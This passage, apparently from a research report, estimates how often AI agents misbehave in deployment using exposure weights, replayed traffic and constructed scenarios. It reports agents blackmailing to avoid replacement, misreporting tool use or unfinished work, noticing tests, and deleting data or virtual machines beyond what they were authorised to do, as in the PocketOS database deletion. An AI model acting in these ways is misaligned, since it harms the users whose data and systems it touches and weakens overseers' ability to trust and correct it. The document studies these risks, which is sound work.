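Engineers who test automated vehicles have a more complete version of this calculation. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to combine the results of simulated driving scenarios into one estimate of risk. For each scenario, engineers multiply the probability of a crash by its consequences and by the scenario's exposure (how often the scenario occurs on the road). They then add the products over all the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work.

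The main difference from agent testing is that vehicle engineers can measure exposure. They identify scenarios in data that vehicles continuously upload as they drive many kilometers, and calculate how common each one is. They then use simulations to estimate crash probabilities. Engineers often select challenging scenarios, but Op den Camp and de Gelder say they should also test common ones, to learn how the system performs across its whole range. To improve coverage, the two propose linking databases so that testers can search scenarios from many regions and sources at once.

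*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) distinguishes a functional scenario, such as another car cutting in, from a concrete one, which fixes every detail. Its method requires the exposure of each functional scenario, as either a rate per hour or a share of driving time, and the probability of each concrete version once that scenario arises. In these terms, "an agent learns that it will be replaced" is a functional scenario, and Summit Bridge is one concrete version of it. A hundred runs with the same emails all test that one version, just as a hundred runs with the same two cars at the same speeds and distance would test only one version of a cut-in.

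The method also starts from a tolerable rate for each level of severity, and an operator could do the same. Suppose the operator will accept one uncaught harmful act per 100,000 agent-hours in thin settings, where agents respond to a provocation with a harmful act 40 percent of the time and 80 percent of those acts go uncaught. Provocations must then occur no more than once in 32,000 agent-hours. For the ten thin deployments in the invented fleet, which together run 200 agent-hours a day, that is one provocation every 160 days. An operator may find it easier to judge whether provocations are rarer than that than to estimate their rate from scratch.

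Vehicle engineers also use rougher measures of exposure. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the safety standard ISO 26262 sorts driving situations into classes from E0, "almost never", to E4, "very frequently". The standard also grades severity and controllability, which is an average driver's ability to avoid the harm. Monitoring plays roughly the same role for agents as controllability does for vehicles. An operator without good logs could at least sort provocations into similar frequency classes to see which scenarios deserve more careful measurement.

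Even measured exposure may not be accurate for automated vehicles. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that some researchers take exposure from the traffic records of human drivers, although automated vehicles may drive differently and so meet different situations. For example, a cautious vehicle that leaves long gaps will probably have more cars cutting in front of it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) likewise argues that exposure depends on the driving system.

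This problem is probably worse for agents. An agent that works badly or annoys its users is more likely to face replacement, so its own behavior raises its provocation rate. Users may stop watching a more reliable agent, which raises the miss probability. Exposure weights from one generation of models may therefore not suit the next, even if the organizations haven't changed.

### How wide the uncertainty is

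Some of the uncertainty comes from the number of runs. The 95 percent interval for zero harmful acts in 20 runs reaches about 16 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 380 runs with no harmful acts. In the sabotage scenario from Lynch and colleagues, ten models showed no covert sabotage in a total of 200 runs. Pooling those runs gives an upper limit of about 1.9 percent for the ten models' average rate, but any single model's rate could still be as high as 16 percent.

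How much this matters depends on the exposure. Suppose 20 runs in thick settings produced no harmful acts, which puts the upper limit on the thick act probability at 16 percent. In the original fleet, thick settings would add few harmful acts even at that limit, because they have only nine unmonitored hours a day. In the variant with larger thick deployments, they have 900. At 16 percent, they would then produce more than twice as many harmful acts as the thin settings do at 40 percent, so 20 runs without a harmful act are far too few to justify ignoring them.

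Uneven weights also shrink the useful size of a test suite. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted scenarios that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose five of a suite's 100 scenarios carry 95 percent of the weight, 0.19 each, and the other 95 share the remaining 0.05. The effective sample size is then about 5.5. If the standard deviation of act rates across scenarios is about 25 percentage points, the margin of error on the average grows from about 5 points with equal weights to about 21 points.

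More runs of the same scenarios would hardly help, because most of this error comes from which five scenarios the testers happened to write. They would need to write more scenarios for the heavily weighted settings. If 95 of the 100 scenarios represented those settings and five represented the rest, all the weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 100. The testers would need at least a rough idea of the real mix before writing the suite.

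None of these intervals includes grading errors or errors in the exposure weights.

### Settings nobody has measured

When part of the real mix has no test results, the analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible population rates. Suppose 30 percent of exposure is in untested settings, and the tested 70 percent has a misbehavior rate of 1 percent. The tested part contributes 0.7 percentage points to the population rate. The untested part contributes nothing if its rate is zero and 30 points if its rate is 100 percent, so the population rate lies between 0.7 and 30.7 percent.

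This range is too wide for most decisions, but it requires no assumptions about the missing settings. Reporting 1 percent for the whole population would require assuming that the untested settings are like the tested ones, which seems unlikely for agents on open-weight models. In its model of misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies expected harm by a factor that can exceed 1 for open weights, partly because users can remove the safety layers and connect the model to autonomous tools.

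An analyst can narrow the range by defending a lower ceiling on the rate in the untested settings. If there is good reason to think this rate is at most ten times the measured one, the population rate is at most 3.7 percent. If the ceiling is 40 percent, the population rate is at most 12.7 percent. Stating the ceiling lets readers who disagree with it substitute their own.

Often the tests record a feature that the usage data do not. For example, the tests record whether a simulated company has an escalation channel, but no usage dataset records how many real deployments have one. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* deals with the medical version of this problem, in which something that changes a treatment's effect appears in the trial data but not in the data on the target population. The researcher tries a range of plausible values for the missing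 figure and reports how the result changes.

Francesca Gomez reported blackmail rates of 38.73 percent without an external escalation channel and 1.21 percent with one. If these rates held in real deployments and 20 percent of deployments had such a channel, the average would be about 31 percent. If 80 percent had one, it would be about 9 percent. A survey question about escalation channels would narrow this range with fewer resources than thousands of further runs. Both rates come from a tuned scenario, so the calculation shows how much the average depends on the unknown share of deployments with a channel, but it doesn't estimate the real rate.

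### When to report a range

The mix matters only if misbehavior rates differ between settings. If the act probability is 2 percent in thick settings and 3 percent in thin ones, every possible mix gives an average between 2 and 3 percent, and a single figure is good enough. If it is 2 percent in thick settings and 40 percent in thin ones, the average is 2 + 38w percent, where w is the thin share, and the published usage data are consistent with almost any value of w. An analyst should then report the range of averages given by all plausible values of w instead of choosing one value.

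A range is more useful when it is tied to a decision. Suppose a company would require human approval for risky commands if the average act probability exceeded 20 percent. The average crosses 20 percent at a thin share of about 47 percent, so the company only needs to know whether its thin share is above or below that value. If the plausible range includes 47 percent, the company should find out more about its agents' working hours or decide which error it would rather make, because relying on the middle of the range would give it false confidence.

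Expected numbers of harmful acts can vary more than the averages do. The table shows unmonitored harmful acts per year in two versions of the invented fleet, still with one provocation per 1,000 agent-hours in thick settings.

| Fleet | Provocations equally common | Ten times rarer in thin settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 2.4 |
| Larger thick deployments (900 unmonitored hours a day) | 30 | 8.9 |

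In the original fleet, thin settings produce at least 97 percent of the acts in both columns, so an operator can safely focus on them even without knowing the provocation rate. In the larger fleet, thin settings produce 78 percent of the acts if provocations are as common there as in other settings, but only 26 percent if they are ten times rarer. Advice about where to put safeguards in the larger fleet therefore depends on how common provocations are in each kind of setting, which nobody has measured.

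The term with the least evidence usually has the widest range. The two ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in Summit Bridge differ by less than a tenth. But an agent might meet a comparable threat anywhere from once a week to once a decade, a difference of more than 500-fold. Another thousand runs would make the blackmail rate slightly more precise and leave the overall estimate almost as uncertain as before.

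### Why weights cannot repair a search for failures

Weights correct for testing some kinds of settings more often than they occur, but not for how testers chose a scenario within each kind. Suppose a replacement threat in a thin company has 100 plausible versions, all equally common. If agents misbehave 80 percent of the time in five of them and never in the other 95, the act probability is 4 percent. A tester who revises the scenario until the agent misbehaves will end up with one of the five and report 80 percent. Multiplying that figure by the correct weight for thin companies still overstates their contribution 20-fold.

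Inverse-probability weighting requires the probability that the search would select each version. Nobody knows those probabilities when the search depends on a researcher's hunches about what to change next. The 95 harmless versions may also have no results to count, because the tester discarded them after a few runs or never wrote them. Some details the tester added may not occur in any real company, in which case the correct weight for the final scenario is zero.

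Luck adds a smaller error. If a tester tries 100 versions, 20 times each, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving in every run, the version with the most harmful acts will typically have about six in 20, or 30 percent. Running that version again removes this error, because the new runs will average 10 percent. It doesn't remove the larger error, because a version that really does cause misbehavior in 80 percent of runs will do so again.

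Testers can still get a usable rate from a search if they plan for it. They could list a range of realistic versions of the scenario and how common each one is, draw from that list with known probabilities, and keep every result, including the uneventful ones. They could also sample more heavily where early runs went wrong, because *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* allows testing to adapt to its own results. But the list would need data on real workplaces, which the published blackmail and fraud scenarios don't have.

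Without such a plan, testers can still use a search to choose a high value to try for settings that nobody has measured. That value is not an upper limit, because another search might find something worse. Testers who want an average can start from real use instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for example, estimates misbehavior rates from a uniform sample of actual traffic.

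## Measuring rates on replayed deployment traffic

A uniform sample of real traffic already contains each kind of conversation in its real proportion, so testers don't need to estimate weights for the settings it covers. An unreleased model has no traffic of its own, so testers take conversations with an older model, replace the older model's reply in each with one written by the new model, and count how often the new replies contain misbehavior. OpenAI introduced a version of this method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026.

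### How a replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* draws user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. For each message, the researchers keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest. The candidate model then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior. The researchers write grading instructions for each kind they want to track, and a second model applies them to every reply. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that contain it. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

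A replay normally covers a single reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The resulting rate combines two terms of the earlier formula, the provocation rate and the act probability. If few users threaten to replace the model, few prefixes contain such a threat, which lowers the rate. Multiplying it by a provocation rate would therefore count provocations twice. The rate also includes unprovoked misbehavior, but not the chance that someone catches the act or the harm the act would do.

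### Forecasts compared with real rates

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine included lying about a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done.

The researchers compared replay with an existing set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI warned in GPT-5.4's system card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The table shows how far apart the rates are for GPT-5.4.

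| Category | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Replay forecast, per 100,000 replies | Real traffic, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The rate on difficult prompts was about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. The prompts produced no cases of non-violent wrongdoing, although it occurred in real use. No single conversion factor would turn these test results into real-use rates, and a factor for blackmail scenarios would probably be at least as hard to find.

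Replay was also better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the nine categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. This evidence is limited because replay's lead comes from only five cases. In three of those, all about extremism, the difficult prompts gave a rate of zero for both models and so predicted no change. The researchers also made nine of the 13 forecasts retrospectively.

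Replay did not beat the simplest alternative, assuming that the previous model's rates will persist. The researchers scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It came closer to the observed rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't use replay just for the categories where rates will change, because nobody knows before a release which ones those are.

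The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The median error across the forecasts was already smaller, at a factor of 1.5 (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

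The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test of the method because the researchers finalized them before looking at the outcomes, though after the model's release. OpenAI explains in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the replay software too much since making them.

### Whether models recognize a replay

Replay largely removes the cues that reveal a constructed test. When GPT-5.2 was given complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation, it classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100 percent of transcripts from conventional tests. Based on its reasoning, it appeared to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the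 model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked. While working, GPT-5.2 also wrote unprompted that it was in an alignment test in about 27 percent of runs designed to tempt it into scheming, 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones.

Later models may be more likely to treat their inputs as a test. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that mentions of being evaluated are much more common from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than from GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers would therefore need to recheck the match between real and replayed traffic for each new model.

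### Replaying an agent's work

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's researchers instead had another model simulate the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

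A separate model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50 percent of the time. In a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol, that model was the judge and picked the simulated one 42 percent of the time.

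There is also some direct evidence that replays can give accurate misbehavior rates, which realistic tool results alone don't guarantee. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates were close to the real ones. Replays also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. In one real case, a user authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost.

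OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The original session is less useful to the simulator when the new model acts differently from the old one. This is a particular problem for rare misbehavior. If the old agent never tried to disable a monitoring system, the session doesn't show what would have happened, and the simulator's output is a guess.

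### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so the company also tested replay on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Users agreed to let their conversations be released in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

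WildChat is much less useful for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most related to agentic work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agentic sessions are much rarer than in Codex. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well public chats would predict the behavior of an agent that runs a company's inbox.

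### What replay misses in thin settings

The main study covers few of the settings where nobody watches an agent. It excludes traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. In most of the remaining traffic, people ask a chatbot questions and read its answers. The Codex study covers agents, but they worked inside OpenAI, which has a security team and automated monitoring. OpenAI cautions that its internal results do not directly measure the safety of external deployments.

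A one-person firm whose agent runs through the API all night therefore contributes nothing to either study. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer probably has no record to replay. Missing logs are also one of the features that make a setting thin, so the method is likely to work worst where an analyst most needs a rate.

A transcript alone may not be enough either. The Codex study used only sessions for which OpenAI could recover the full state of the code. This is easier for code because programmers routinely save old versions, but few firms keep a copy of every inbox, calendar and bank account as it stood when the agent took each step. A simulator could invent the missing details, but the replay would then start to resemble a constructed scenario.

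Sampling by message also gives long unattended runs too little weight, because a message that starts four hours of work counts the same as one that starts a minute of work. Extending replay to API traffic would correct this only if the researchers also recorded how long each run lasted and whether anyone could have stopped it.

Small operators could fill part of the gap by saving their agents' sessions and replaying them on a new model, even an open-weight one, before switching to it. Each result would describe only that operator, but pooled results from many small firms would be the closest available measure of behavior in thin settings. The firms that volunteer would probably be more careful than average, since they would already be keeping logs.

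### Rare events

Even complete logs wouldn't reveal the rarest failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing it.

A harmful act that is rare overall may be fairly common within a rare setting. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a thin, unmonitored setting, and the agent does something harmful after one in 10,000 of those messages. The overall rate is then one in 10 million. A uniform sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 from the thin setting and probably no harmful acts.

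OpenAI's researchers suggest sampling the riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for the imbalance. In this example, they could draw half of the million messages from the thin setting and expect about 50 harmful acts. Multiplying the measured rate of one in 10,000 by the setting's real share of one in 1,000 gives the correct overall rate.

That correction requires an exposure weight. If the thin setting's real share were one in 100, the same 50 harmful acts would imply an overall rate ten times as high. OpenAI can count the share in its own logs if it can recognize the thin settings. For deployments outside those logs, the share must come from other usage data, which don't yet exist. The logs must also be large enough to sample from. If a setting's share is one in 1,000, they must contain 500 million messages to supply 500,000 from that setting.

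Other techniques make rare replies easier to find, but they also don't measure how often users send the prompts that lead to those replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and then reweighting them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply is given a weight of one-thousandth. This gives the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt.

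*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior in stages. The researchers generate artificial prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme replies, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach the most extreme one in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of behavior such as extremely long replies. However, the estimates changed substantially with the method of generating prompts, and the researchers say the estimates do not measure how common the behavior is in deployment.

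None of these techniques helps with behavior that no old conversation gave the new model a chance to show. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend continuing other tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

### Combining replay with constructed scenarios

Replay could supply the rate for settings that leave usable records, and constructed scenarios could supply the act probability for the rest of the real mix. Only the scenario part would need a separate provocation rate. The analyst would convert both to the same unit, multiply each by its exposure weight, and add the results.

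Suppose replay covers 95 percent of agent-hours and finds two harmful acts per 100,000 hours. The other 5 percent is unrecorded. For those hours, scenario tests show a 10 percent chance of a harmful act per provocation, and the analyst thinks provocations occur between once per 1,000 hours and once per 100,000. The combined rate is then between 1.9 and 2.4 acts per 100,000 hours, which is narrow enough for most purposes. If half of all hours are unrecorded, the range widens to between about 1 and 6. Replay is therefore less useful to the analyst when more agent work goes unrecorded.

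Replay could also improve the scenarios. Testers could search real prefixes for events such as an announced replacement, which would give a provocation rate for recorded settings and examples of how people phrase such news. They could then change one feature of a real prefix, such as removing the colleague who reviews the agent's emails, and see whether the agent behaves differently. Such a test might be harder for the agent to recognize as a test. Igor Ivanov, who designed a set of scheming tests called LURE, reports that he made them indistinguishable from production data.

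Testers could check the scenarios against replayed traffic in a setting that does have records, but they would have to compare the misbehavior rates themselves, not only the model rankings. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by their behavior on WildChat and found almost the same order as Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios about high-stakes misbehavior. They suggest that both methods may reflect a general tendency toward safe behavior, or that common, minor failures may largely determine Petri's scores. In either case, a scenario suite could rank models correctly and still give rates hundreds of times too high. Even after comparing rates, an analyst would have to assume that the same relationship holds in settings without records.

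## Whether thin settings lose oversight and stakes together

The damage from an agent's harmful acts depends on what the agent can reach, so even an accurate rate of those acts, from replays or from scenarios, would not measure it. For example, an agent that sorts a hobbyist's photographs overnight has nobody watching it, but it has no executive to blackmail and no customers to harm. If most thin settings are like this, a high misbehavior rate from a thin simulation overstates the harm to expect in those settings.

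### The argument for a smaller risk

The argument has three premises:

1. Thin settings lack oversight, so nobody is likely to catch a harmful act in time.
2. They also lack the executives, secrets and conflicts that provoke drastic acts.
3. They hold few assets worth harming, so an uncaught act does little damage.

The Summit Bridge scenario is alarming because it combines a serious conflict with a lack of safeguards. If all three premises are true, that combination should be rare. A real company with a conflict that serious would probably have other managers, a legal department and some check on outgoing mail. A one-person firm might have none of these safeguards, but it would also have no executives.

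The three premises concern, respectively, the miss probability, the provocation rate and the severity in the formula for expected harm. The second and third can fail separately. One agent may constantly run into trouble on a computer that holds nothing valuable, so it misbehaves often but does little damage. Another may have the password to a company's bank account and meet a serious provocation once in ten years. Evidence that provocations are rare in thin settings therefore doesn't show how much damage the rare cases do.

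If the first premise is wrong, the risk is even smaller, since a small operator with a good automated reviewer would have some oversight as well as low stakes. Errors in the other two premises would make the risk larger, so critics of the argument have to challenge those. None of the premises concerns the act probability, so a defender can accept that agents in thin settings respond to a provocation with a harmful act 40 percent of the time.

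### Why averages can't simply be multiplied

For each deployment, let u be the fraction of its agent-hours that are unmonitored and d the severity of an uncaught act there. If every average gives each agent-hour equal weight, then

average of (u × d) = (average of u) × (average of d) + covariance of u and d

The covariance is positive if severity tends to be high where oversight is lacking. Arguing for a smaller risk amounts to claiming that the covariance is negative, meaning that severity tends to be low there.

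In the invented fleet, thin deployments run 200 agent-hours a day, with 80 percent unmonitored, and thick ones run 180, with 5 percent unmonitored. Suppose severity d is 1 in thin settings and 10 in thick ones. Averaged over all agent-hours, the unmonitored share u is about 0.445 and d is about 5.26, so their product is 2.34. But multiplying u by d within each type of setting before averaging gives 0.66. The covariance is −1.68, and an analyst who ignored it would overstate the harm by a factor of about 3.6.

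If severity were instead 10 in thin settings and 1 in thick ones, the covariance would be +1.68. The product of the averages would be 2.55, below the correct figure of 4.23.

The five-term formula avoids this error as long as the analyst gives each setting its own severity. The error is easier to make with published averages. Even if most agent actions carry little risk and most have a person involved, most of the risky actions could still be unwatched. A reader who sees only the two averages may therefore be wrong to conclude that unwatched, high-risk actions are very rare.

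The same identity can include provocations if u is the number of uncaught harmful acts per agent-hour instead of the unmonitored fraction. Severity is still a separate variable.

### How much lower stakes would change the total

Suppose an uncaught harmful act costs $10,000 in either kind of setting, and one provocation occurs per 1,000 agent-hours. The invented fleet runs 160 unmonitored hours a day in thin settings and nine in thick ones. A provocation leads to a harmful act 40 percent of the time in thin settings and 2 percent of the time in thick ones. Uncaught acts then cost about $234,000 a year. If an act in a thin setting costs only $1,000, the total falls to about $24,000, although there are still about 23 harmful acts a year.

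Thin settings still account for 97 percent of the remaining harm. The two kinds of setting would do equal harm only if an act in a thick setting cost this many times as much as one in a thin setting:

break-even severity ratio = (160 × 0.40) / (9 × 0.02) ≈ 356

If provocations are also ten times rarer in thin settings, the ratio falls to about 36. With both discounts, the fleet's total is about $3,000 a year, and thin settings account for 78 percent of it.

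The break-even ratio is much lower in the version of the fleet with larger thick deployments.

| Fleet | Provocations equally common | Ten times rarer in thin settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original (9 unmonitored thick hours a day) | 356 | 36 |
| Larger thick deployments (900 a day) | 3.6 | 0.36 |

A ratio below 1 means that misbehavior in thick settings does more total harm even if each act is equally harmful everywhere. In the bottom right cell, an act in a thin setting would have to do about 2.8 times as much harm as one in a thick setting for the totals to be equal.

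The ratio of 356 is also sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. If the thick act probability were 16 percent, roughly the highest value consistent with no harmful acts in 20 runs, the ratio would be 44. If automated reviewers cut the unmonitored share of thin hours to 5 percent, it would be about 22.

Lower stakes in thin settings can therefore make total harm much smaller without changing where most of it occurs. Whether they shift most of the harm to thick settings depends largely on how many hours agents run unmonitored in large organizations, which the usage data don't establish.

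### When a few hours hold most of the danger

A few costly cases can erase the discount. Suppose severity, in thousands of dollars, is 10 in thick settings. In thin settings it is 1 for 99 percent of unmonitored hours and 1,000 for the other 1 percent, perhaps because the agent has found a password to a live customer database. The average for thin settings is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11, slightly above the 10 for thick settings, even though severity in a typical thin hour is still 1.

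The rare dangerous hours account for 91 percent of the expected harm in thin settings, but an operator might not notice them for years. The ten thin deployments produce about 23 uncaught harmful acts a year, and only one in 100 of those would fall in a dangerous hour, or about one every four years. In most years, the operator would find only acts that cost $1,000 each and might reasonably conclude that the stakes were low.

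Losses from human misconduct are similarly uneven. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. The median loss was $104,000, but the average was $1,457,000, about 14 times as much. One case in five cost at least $1 million. Nobody knows whether harm from agents follows the same pattern, but an analyst who treated the median fraud loss as the average would greatly underestimate the losses.

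### Anthropic's scores for risk and autonomy

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closest to measuring whether oversight and stakes go together. Claude scored tool calls from the company's public API for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. The risk score reflects how much harm the action could do if something went wrong. The autonomy score reflects how independently the agent seemed to be working, from following explicit instructions to making its own decisions. Anthropic then clustered similar actions and averaged the scores in each cluster.

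| Cluster of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Making cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting disguised code to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

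Most of these examples support the argument that the risk is smaller. Agents worked most independently on chores such as health checks and reminders, while people gave closer instructions for medical records and chemicals. Anthropic's plot of all the clusters also has few points in the corner where both scores are high, though the last row of the table falls there.

The examples are weaker evidence of a trade-off between risk and autonomy than they seem, because Anthropic chose them for being extreme on one or the other. Even if the two were unrelated, most clusters with an unusually high score on one would have an ordinary score on the other, so the list would still appear to show a trade-off.

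Few clusters were both high-risk and highly autonomous because high-risk actions were rare at every level of autonomy. If 5 percent of clusters were high-risk and 20 percent were highly autonomous, only 1 percent would be both, even if the two were unrelated. The data would support a negative covariance only if high-risk actions were rarer among autonomous agents than among closely directed ones.

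Another result from the same study counts against the argument. A person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Calls with no visible person were therefore about 2.5 times as common in complex work. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who may bring the harder tasks, tend to give agents more independence.

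The result shows that people don't automatically watch more closely when the work becomes harder. But harder tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. Writing a compiler is hard but rarely dangerous, while one simple command can delete a customer database. The result would show that less oversight goes with higher severity only if complex tasks also tended to have higher stakes, which seems likely for security work but less clear for programming in general.

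### What scores for single calls leave out

The cluster averages have the same weakness as the average for thin settings. If 990 calls in a cluster of 1,000 score 1 for risk and the other ten score 10, the average is 1.09, practically the same as for the health checks in the table. Anthropic also intends the scores to compare actions, not to measure risk exactly, so a call that scores 10 could do far more than ten times as much harm as a call that scores 1.

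Scoring calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up across a session. An agent may read a customer list in one call and write an email in another, and each call may look ordinary. If the email contains the list, the agent has leaked it, but the separate scores won't show this.

The score also covers only the action the agent took, not the others it could have taken. An agent that checks a server's health may hold a password that lets it erase the server. Its health checks deserve a low score, but the severity term in the formula concerns the harmful act, here the erasure. An agent with a long record of harmless calls could therefore still belong to a high-severity setting.

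The high-risk, high-autonomy corner would be even emptier without the probable security evaluations, but the small clusters that Anthropic leaves out might fill part of it. A high autonomy score also doesn't mean that nobody reviews the agent's work.

The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected uses with both high risk and high autonomy to become more common as agents spread beyond software engineering. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives some idea of how that might happen. It examined 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It estimated the stakes from a survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation.

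Most tools that let agents act, rather than just read or analyze, support occupations with medium stakes. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually help with the less serious tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorize prescriptions. These results favor the third premise, at least for public tools.

Finance is the main exception. High-stakes financial occupations had disproportionately many action tools, and the number of public servers (programs that offer tools to agents) able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein found that action tools grew from 27 to 65 percent of tool downloads in 16 months, largely because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Stein concludes that potentially consequential actions are occurring in the least controlled environments, meaning technical environments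 such as the open web, not organizations without reviewers.

A one-person firm can therefore easily give an agent access to money, but the study can't show how many have, because download data doesn't show who installed a tool, whether an agent used it, or whether anyone was watching.

### Small operators with valuable access

A small company may look after other people's data and money, which the third premise overlooks when it treats a setting with few people as one with little to lose. For example, *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on automated security assessments, tested its system on a real 15-person company that had legal duties to protect health data but no security program.

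In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credential problem during a routine task. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account, reported by Landymore in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, it found an access token with far broader powers than anyone at the company knew about. It used the token to delete the live database and its recent backups in nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen could hardly have stopped it.

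Nobody had threatened the agent, and the deletion was not a drastic act of self-preservation. It would have happened even if the second premise is correct about executives and secrets. But Landymore cautions that the founder relied heavily on the agent's explanation of what went wrong, which may not match the real cause.

Such access may be common among coding agents. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), which draws on field observations and existing security guidance, lists recurring patterns in which agents have more power than their task requires. In one, an agent can read passwords that grant broader access or last longer than it needs. In another, an ordinary programming session can reach a company's live systems without crossing any explicit boundary. The list describes how low-stakes work becomes high-stakes, but doesn't show how often this happens.

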